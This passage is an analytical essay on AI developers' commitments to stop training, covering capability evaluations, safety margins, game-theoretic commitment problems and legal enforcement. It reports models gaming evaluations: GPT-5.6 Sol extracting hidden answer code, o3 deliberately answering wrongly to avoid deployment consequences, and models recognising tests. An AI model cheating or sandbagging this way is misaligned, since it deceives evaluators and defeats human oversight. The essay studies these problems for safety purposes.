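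The obvious remedy is to write harder tests, which METR did in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

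Long tests are slow and expensive to make. Timing a person on a task of about 160 hours means paying a skilled professional for about a month of full-time work, and one person's time is a poor estimate of the average. METR could easily spend a year building a suite of tests that is too easy for the next few models.

### Cheating and scoring

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons from the same runs. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

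METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR also discarded the runs in which Sol cheated, which gave an estimate of 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval for that estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

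When a model cheats on a test, counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. But finding a weakness in the scoring software is also a skill, and to someone worried about hacking it may matter more than the skill being tested.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. A developer that had promised to stop at 24 hours could have continued under METR's usual method but would have had to stop under either of the other two, so a developer making such a promise has to specify in it how evaluators should count cheating.

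### Models that recognise tests

A model may act differently when it realises it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation itself. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

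Those figures are more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at it. Counts based on what a model writes also miss any recognition that it doesn't write down.

A test score understates a model's ability if the model recognises the test and deliberately does worse, which evaluators call sandbagging. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower the score, because the model may do just as well or better. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had sometimes given wrong answers on purpose when a high score would have counted against its deployment. This seems to be uncommon, and the tests were designed to provoke it. But a stop commitment creates that kind of situation, because a high score stops the developer from building or using more capable models.

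Evaluators can't yet rule out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. A little further training on the test task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

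### Ten failures in ten attempts

Even with a perfect harness, a model may fail through bad luck. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this equal to 5% and solves for *p*:

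(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so *p* is about 0.26. A model that failed all ten times could still succeed about one time in four. METR runs each task six times, and six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. Thirty failures lower that limit to about 10%, and 299 are needed to bring it below 1%.

A low success rate can be enough to do harm when someone can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. An attacker who could make 300 attempts without getting caught would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

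Epoch AI's extra attempts are easy to misread in the same way. Astra failed all 172 attempts on the problems it never solved, which would put its success rate below 2% only if the problems were equally hard. Epoch AI ran Astra on most of those problems only two to five times each. Five failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and two failures with one of up to 78%. Some of the problems may be far beyond Astra, while others might have needed only a few more tries.

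The formula accounts only for luck, because it describes the model's success rate with the harness, budget and scoring that the evaluator used.

### When tests overstate ability

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The best-known cause is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions or their answers. Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for it in 2024 by writing a fresh version of a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several models scored noticeably worse on the new questions, though the best models' scores barely dropped. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the problem by using unsolved questions, but this protection is temporary because later models may train on the solutions.

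Noise can look like progress too. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make improvements, but these disappeared when METR checked them carefully. Reporters can also make mistakes. TNW admitted that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

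The biggest doubt is whether good scores carry over to real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. It also says that its human testers probably take longer than an expert who already knew the project would, which makes time horizons look too long. In a 2025 follow-up, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. The model passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of its work was good enough for the projects to accept without changes.

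Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons on real work. The comparison is rough, but ratios that large are hard to dismiss. People at work may give AI vague instructions or save the hardest jobs for it, in which case its record would partly reflect how they used it.

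These errors don't usefully cancel out, because they affect different abilities. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so hacking is close to the tidy tasks in benchmarks, and the main worry is that the test missed something. Choosing a research direction is much messier, so a developer that relies on coding benchmarks to decide whether AI could replace its researchers may well stop too early. That would hurt the company but wouldn't endanger anyone else.

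### What evaluators can do about the gap

Evaluators estimate a model's real ability better when the developer helps them. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. The railfree version matters because a model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same score as one that can't. The raw reasoning helps evaluators find cheating. METR also checks whether a model ran out of computing budget before it could finish.

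Outside evaluators who can't train a model may miss most of the improvement available to its developer. METR reported in 2024 that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its success rate on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's own attempts with better tools and prompts added only eight points, which could have been chance. This difference is a good reason for a stop commitment to require the developer to give evaluators the best harness its own staff use and to fine-tune the model on the kind of task in the test.

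Evaluators can also repeat a test at several budgets. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found its limit. If the score has levelled off, the harness may still be limiting it, as Astra's scores show, so a second harness is worth trying before drawing a conclusion.

None of this completely closes the gap between test results and what a model can do, because nobody can test a technique that doesn't exist yet. Good elicitation does make it less likely that a customer will need only a week to find a capability the developer missed.

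### What a developer can honestly say

After a negative result, a developer can report what it tried and what happened, but it can't honestly say that the model is unable to do the task. Suppose a model failed all 30 attempts to break into a test network. The developer could report that the final version failed every attempt, with the best harness its staff had and up to $1,000 per attempt, and that this is compatible with a success rate of up to about 10% under those conditions. It should also report how it counted cheating, whether the model seemed to recognise the test, and whether staff had tried fine-tuning the model.

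In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to two dangers, automated AI research and AI that copies itself and escapes control. METR put the model's time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, a range that shows how uncertain the measurement was.

METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement is reasonable, and METR was open about its basis. But OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

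It is easier to argue that a model falls short of AGI than that it can't hack a bank, because under most definitions a model that lacks even one important human ability isn't AGI. The developer still has to show that the weakness is real. In early July, Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 looked like good evidence of such a weakness, but by the end of the month OpenAI had tripled them by changing two settings. A developer that says its model falls short of AGI should therefore date the statement, name the software used in the test, and repeat the test when better software becomes available.

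## Setting the stopping point early enough

A developer usually learns late what its model can do, and its tests probably understate the model's abilities. The developer therefore has to stop early, leaving a safety margin between the point where it stops and the point it has promised not to cross.

In stepwise development, the developer estimates how capable its next model could be and trains it only if even a surprisingly good result would stay below the line. It then tests the model and decides whether there is room for another step. This works only if each step is shorter than the distance left and the developer has the results of one step before taking the next.

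That second condition is already hard to meet. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. At that pace, a company that needed 90 days to understand each model would soon fall behind. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that the problem gets worse as AI speeds up research, because each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check whether it is safe to use in building the next.

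### Anthropic's buffers

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave numbers for these steps. Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic aimed to set the tests' warning level so that a model that reached it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

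A model just under the warning level at one test could grow fourfold before the next test and still be short of the danger point by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. That margin had to cover every other error, including poor elicitation. A single overlooked technique could have exceeded it, since most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on some task.

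The buffer also covers less time when progress speeds up. At the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated, a sixfold increase took about six months (ln 6 / ln 35 ≈ 0.5 years). METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores. If growth in effective compute sped up by the same factor, the buffer would last about 97 days. A developer that needed 90 days to evaluate a model would then have about a week left.

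Anthropic loosened its testing requirements in October 2024. It kept the fourfold rule as a trigger for a full assessment but extended the interval from three months to six, partly because it thought the shorter one led to rushed tests. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round. A careful test every six months may well be better than a hasty one every three, but an outsider can hold a company to a number much more easily than to an informal forecast.

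The current version, which dropped the pause pledge, dates from February 2026 and relies on published risk reports and plans for safety work. It appears to have no numerical buffer. The closest equivalent is its threshold for research speed, which is two years of progress in one year. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development by the time it reaches that speed. The company could miss this deadline for safeguards without noticing, since research speed becomes apparent only after several models. A buffer would require Anthropic to have the safeguards ready at a lower speed, such as 1.5 times the old pace.

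### Can a developer predict the next step?

A developer can forecast quite well how accurately its next model will predict text, because the error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. OpenAI used such a curve to predict GPT-4's score in advance. Particular abilities are harder to forecast, partly because many of them require a model to get a long series of steps right.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, gets one try at each, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack with probability *p*^32. That is 3% when *p* is 90%, 19% when it is 95%, and 52% when it is 98%. A steady improvement in reliability at each step therefore turns a model that almost always fails the full attack into one that succeeds about half the time.

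Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. Evaluators who give credit for each step can detect an ability as it develops. But an attacker still needs the whole attack to work, so the danger can rise as suddenly as the all-or-nothing score.

David Owen of Epoch AI tested such forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) by predicting models' scores from those of models trained with about a tenth of the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for a broad collection of tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Stop commitments usually concern particular abilities, so the larger error is the relevant one. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable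 for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time.

In one encouraging result, reported in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task they wanted to forecast, which made the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would. This let them predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute, the size of Anthropic's old step. But they used ordinary benchmarks such as school mathematics, and nobody seems to have shown that the method works for hacking or AI research in a frontier model.

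These studies predate the models of 2026, and people who follow frontier models closely have had surprises since. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the index scores of its own models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was within about a point of the line. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

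The average pace of progress over several years is easier to estimate than the next model's ability. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, using more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimated horizons of individual models were much less stable, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer could therefore know the trend well and still badly misjudge its newest model's ability.

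### A worked margin

Suppose a developer promises never to build a model with a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours). This limit and the three allowances below are only illustrations.

The first allowance is for the evaluation lag. Assume the developer needs 90 days to reliably find out what a model can do and continues development in the meantime. If horizons double every 122 days, they grow by a factor of 2^(90/122) = 1.67 during those 90 days.

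The next step is to account for the elicitation gap by assuming that the best user could get twice the horizon that the evaluators measured. Nobody has a good general estimate of this factor, but two isn't extreme, given GPT-5.6 Sol's threefold gain on ARC-AGI-3.

The last allowance is a factor of 2.5 for forecast error, in case the newest model beats the trend. If index scores translated directly into time horizons, Mythos Preview's five-month lead would be worth a factor of about 2.4. The developer therefore has to stop when its measured horizon reaches

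167 / (1.67 × 2 × 2.5) = 167 / 8.35 = 20 hours

METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In May, METR called its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable, so a developer using those tests could not have told when it had reached its 20-hour stopping point. It would have had to stop at 16 hours or find longer tasks first. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, which should help.

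If Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026 and the trend continued, the best models passed 20 hours by about May and would have been at roughly 65 hours by the end of November. This extrapolation suggests that a developer with this margin should have stopped in the spring. METR's June result for Sol was either 11 or 71 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, so it would not have shown whether models had passed 20 hours.

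The answer also depends on the assumptions. Each of the first four rows changes only one of them, and the last row changes all four.

| Assumption | Value used above | More relaxed | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lag | 90 days | 14 days: stop at 31 hours | 180 days: stop at 12 hours |
| Growth of horizons | 8-fold a year | 3.3-fold: stop at 25 hours | 10-fold: stop at 19 hours |
| Elicitation gap | 2 | 1.5: stop at 27 hours | 3: stop at 13 hours |
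| Forecast error | 2.5 | 1.5: stop at 33 hours | 5.5: stop at 9 hours |
| All four | Stop at 20 hours | Stop at 71 hours | Stop at 3 hours |

The growth rate makes the least difference to the stopping point, though it gets most of the public attention. Its two values in the table come from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that compares METR's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year with a recent pace of tenfold, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Forecast error matters far more. Its cautious value of 5.5 is the top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 (66 hours) divided by METR's estimate (12 hours). With all four cautious values, the developer should have stopped at a horizon of about three hours, which is the figure Lee gives for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

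The elicitation gap and the forecast error are probably related, because a better harness lets users get more out of a model and can also make the next model look better than the trend. If they were independent, a developer could object that multiplying the allowances assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If factors of 2 and 2.5 were also equally unlikely extremes, it could instead combine their logarithms as √((ln 2)² + (ln 2.5)²) = 1.15, which gives a joint factor of about 3.2 instead of 5, and a stopping point of 32 hours.

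Multiplying the allowances also assumes that each doubling of the horizon is an equally big step. Fithian found this roughly true for tasks longer than half an hour, but the data contain few tasks as long as 20 hours. The lengths of long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR released its current suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. That correction would raise Mythos Preview's horizon from 16 hours to between 20 and 24, putting the model over the limit.

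A model can also do some month-long tasks before its horizon reaches the 167-hour line. On METR's curve, with *β* set to 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon completes about 11% of 167-hour tasks. In practice, success varies even among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer worried about a particular month-long project, such as designing a better training method, would have to test models on it directly.

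Naam found benchmark horizons at least 33 times as long as those on real work, so he would say that 20 hours is much too low. If the promise meant a month of real work, the same margin would let a company continue until its benchmark horizon was about 660 hours. He also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a serious argument against using benchmark hours to set a stopping point for office work, but a weaker one for hacking, which is closer to what the benchmarks test.

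### The case for stopping before the danger is visible

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Because training past that point could be catastrophic, they want conservative limits that apply before anyone trains such a system.

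Acting before a dangerous model is trained is more practical than acting afterwards. Preventing a large training run means controlling large clusters of specialised chips. Once the model exists, someone also has to control the computers that run it, which would require more invasive measures. If the model could automate much of AI research, control would be harder still, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for restrictions on chips. Waiting also gives the chips time to spread and become harder to track.

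Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used to train R1, which anyone has been able to download since January 2025. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason for a low ceiling, but it doesn't determine how low, and 10^24 could be too strict today and too loose in five years. The proposal partly addresses this by also restricting research into better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like that could arrive with little warning.

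Häggström makes a similar argument with the image of a driver in fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who is doing 90 km/h and can hardly see his own hand. Häggström compared Amodei's September call for slower progress to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei announced the waiting periods, Häggström said he should have written 85 instead of 50. He had already used the image in April, in his talk *The fog is thick*.

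Slowing down in fog saves a driver if he can then stop within the distance he can see. If he can't see at all, he reaches the edge later but still goes over. Similarly, a developer's tests must give enough warning to cover how much its models improve before it has the results and acts on them. Taking smaller steps doesn't help by itself either. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of crossing the line unnoticed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. Testing between steps lowers that figure only if the tests would detect a model that was getting close.

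### The case for going on and testing

People who favor continuing development think developers can predict progress reasonably far ahead. Average progress has been fairly steady for years, and an ability that grows gradually will probably be weak and unreliable at first. For example, evaluators who track a model's success on each of the 32 steps of a network attack should notice it improving well before it can complete the whole attack every time.

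Amodei has also argued that what the dangers are is "an empirical question", as he told TIME's *Inside Anthropic* in 2024, and that developers can only answer it by building and studying powerful systems. He is partly right, because nobody could study how models behave when they recognise a test until some models could recognise one. But a developer can learn a great deal from the models it already has, and nobody can tell from the argument when the next experiment would be too dangerous to run.

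Karnofsky warns that premature rules for poorly understood risks could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He proposes starting with rough commitments and improving them, which works when an early mistake is small enough to learn from.

Slower development can give companies useful time without a full halt. Amodei said that Anthropic's six-week delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests the company had been moving faster than its security staff could keep up with. Amodei also claims that with the right choices AI companies can make the risks "very small". thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

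### What an early stop costs

In the worked example, the developer stops at 20 hours instead of 167. The difference is about three doublings (log₂ 8.35), or roughly a year of progress at 122 days per doubling. During the halt, the company gives up new products, and the public waits longer for any medical or scientific advances the better models would have produced. If the true elicitation gap was 1 and the forecast was accurate, most of that loss was unnecessary.

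A developer that stops too early can write longer tests, shorten the lag, and resume if it finds that it had more room than it thought. If it stops too late, it may not be able to correct the mistake, because the model already exists and may have helped to build another. This favours a generous margin when the danger is loss of control or mass death, but much less so when the developer mainly fears lost jobs or embarrassing mistakes, which people can partly put right afterwards.

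The objection companies take most seriously is that their rivals will continue. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. A year's margin would use up that whole lead. In June, Anthropic therefore supported a pause only if labs in several countries stopped too, according to Fortune (2026).

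MIRI's researchers largely agree about the rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so they want a halt that covers every country. Häggström disagrees and wants OpenAI and Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. A company that stopped would no longer add to the risk and would show that it believed its own warnings, but rivals could still build the system it feared.

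Governments could prepare for a halt without deciding now when to begin one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the necessary laws, institutions and monitoring equipment an "Off Switch". They favour an eventual halt, though they list slower benefits from AI among its drawbacks. But they argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop. With that ability in place, AI would also advance less between the decision to stop and the actual halt, so a developer could safely use a smaller margin.

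## Making the promise binding

A company can choose a clear trigger, test its models in time and leave a generous margin, and still carry on when it reaches the stopping point. Economists and game theorists have studied this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy believes it will fight. His example closest to business is the right to be sued, which helps a company borrow because lenders won't trust a company they can't take to court. In Schelling's terms, a promise is credible when breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

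Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a sincere promise can still fail. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people build houses anyway, the government's best policy is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call the original plan time-inconsistent because it was best when the government made it but not when the government has to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that the government can't easily change later, such as a law against building houses on the flood plain.

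A stop commitment can be time-inconsistent in the same way, even if the company's leaders meant every word of it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them can both raise the risk of disaster, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. The risk also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close knows that cutting corners could decide it. The model is very simple, but it suggests that outside inspectors should tell rivals whether a company has stopped without telling them how capable its AI is.

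### A toy case

Imagine that disaster lies at one of 100 equally likely steps in AI development, and nobody knows which. Each step earns a developer 2, and disaster costs it 100. After *k* safe steps, the chance that the next one is fatal is 1/(100 − *k*), so a developer that looks one step ahead continues as long as

2 > 100/(100 − *k*)

On the first step, the expected loss is 1 and the gain is 2. After 49 safe steps, the expected loss from the next step is 100/51, or about 1.96, so it is still just worth taking. After 50, the expected loss is exactly 2, and the developer stops. By then it has run a 50% risk of disaster, although every step was worth taking when considered alone. The whole plan even has an expected profit of 25.5.

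If the developer had to bear the 1,000 that society loses in a disaster, the first step would carry an expected loss of 10 and the developer would never start. If the developer knew which step was fatal, it would stop just before that step, earning 99 on average with no risk.

A penalty can work even if no one knows where the danger is. Suppose the developer has promised to stop after ten steps. It can expect to gain about 18.2 by breaking the promise and continuing to the halfway point, so a fine of 19 is enough to deter it if it is certain to be fined. If it has only a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than 36. Any way of binding a developer therefore depends on who decides that it has broken its promise, who can detect the breach, and how large the penalty is.

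Suppose the developer has a rival that will take every step regardless, and both companies lose 100 if either causes a disaster. Stopping no longer protects the developer from a disaster, and the developer loses 2 for each step it skips, so it never stops.

### What happens when nobody knows where the line is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how an unknown danger point affects cooperation. They had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about the climate. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten for €0.10 each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

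When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten bought enough. All ten did so in a version where the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In another version, a computer picked the threshold at random between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Only one group out of ten reduced its chance of disaster, and that chance was still 93%. These players pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold (15.8 chips each, compared with 14.7), but their groups bought about half as many chips (77, compared with 151).

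Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 2014). The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same games.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
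| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the third row, where uncertainty was only a little higher, every group failed.

Barrett and Dannenberg's theory had predicted a change in behavior at that point. Suppose everyone else buys their share of the chips needed to be safe, and one player considers buying one chip fewer. That saves €0.95, the €1 price minus the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. If the possible thresholds span 10 chips, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. Disaster costs the player €15, so the average loss is €1.50 and the chip is worth buying. If the thresholds span 20 chips, the average loss is only €0.75, so the player keeps the money. The two choices are equally good when the span is 15/0.95,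 or about 15.8 chips.

The developer in the toy case follows the same logic and stops once the fatal step must be among the next 100/2 = 50 steps. Evaluators can therefore change a developer's behaviour without finding the exact danger point, but they have to narrow it down further as the profit from each step grows relative to the loss.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

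AI companies are in some ways better placed than the students in the games. The students played anonymously for small sums and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge, while AI companies deal with each other for years and make their pledges in public. Companies can also test their models between steps and learn something about where the danger lies.

Other differences make the companies' problem harder. Unlike the companies, the students knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) tested games without known odds, and players cooperated even less. In the chip game, generous players could make up for a selfish one, but a single AI company can cross a dangerous line alone. Some developers also doubt that such a line exists. AI companies probably share the problem seen in these games, but the percentages are unlikely to be the same.

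Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement that doesn't rely on fear of the disaster. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so even a government that doubted the science had a good reason to join.

### Charters, contracts and deposits

A company can try to bind itself through its governing documents. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trustees could replace directors who ignored a promise to stop. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. Also, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue the directors for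 neglecting the public purpose, and they would lose money if the company stopped.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California act as an outside check on OpenAI, and they have no financial stake in the company. When it restructured in October 2025, they obtained conditions, including a safety committee with the power to halt releases. However, that power would not stop the company from training AGI and using it internally.

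Formal authority may also fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Amodei believes that staff can push companies in the right direction. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take much more interest in it. Such pressure could work well for inexpensive practices, but is less likely to work for a halt that would sharply reduce the value of employees' shares.

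A contract gives someone outside the company the right to enforce the promise. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft showed that a commercial partner may trade such a right away, so the party holding it should gain nothing from further development. A developer could, for example, deposit a large sum with an independent trustee, who would give it to charity if arbitrators found that the developer had trained a model beyond its limit. No leading developer appears to have done this. The deposit would have to exceed what the developer expected to earn by continuing, which could be billions of dollars for a frontier model.

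A promise on a website has some legal force even without a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors in a listed company can sue over misleading statements. Such lawsuits could soon matter for Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But both kinds of case usually depend on a statement that was misleading when the company made it. A company that meant its promise and later changed its mind, as in the situation Kydland and Prescott described, has a good defence.

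### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers, which makes breaches easier to discover. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fines under both laws are tiny compared with the value of a frontier model.

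A developer can also change its framework. California requires it to publish a significant change within 30 days and give its reasons, so the public would find out if it deleted a promise to stop, but the deletion would be lawful even shortly before the promise came due. It also matters which document contains the promise, because Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi complains that Anthropic is willing to have one document for the law and another "for real".

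The EU has larger penalties. Under the code of practice for the AI Act, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a company may continue developing one of the most capable models only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is close to a commitment to stop. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and lenient criteria would weaken the commitment.

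Laws that rely on companies to report their own incidents need precise terms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, the "critical" incidents that companies had to report still had no settled definition.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which would move the developer in the toy case closer to bearing the full 1,000. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed every AI regulation. thezvi agrees, and both say liability isn't enough by itself.

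A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If it is worth 100 and causes damage of 1,000, its owners lose only 100, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no court to hear the case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the company had also risked a catastrophe it could never have paid for. The developer would then pay for some of the risk before a disaster. However, courts would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, which is especially difficult when nobody knows where the danger lies.

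### Letting outsiders see a breach

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have both an internal team and an independent evaluator check that the monitoring works, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

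Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the accord's four layers specifies when a company must stop.

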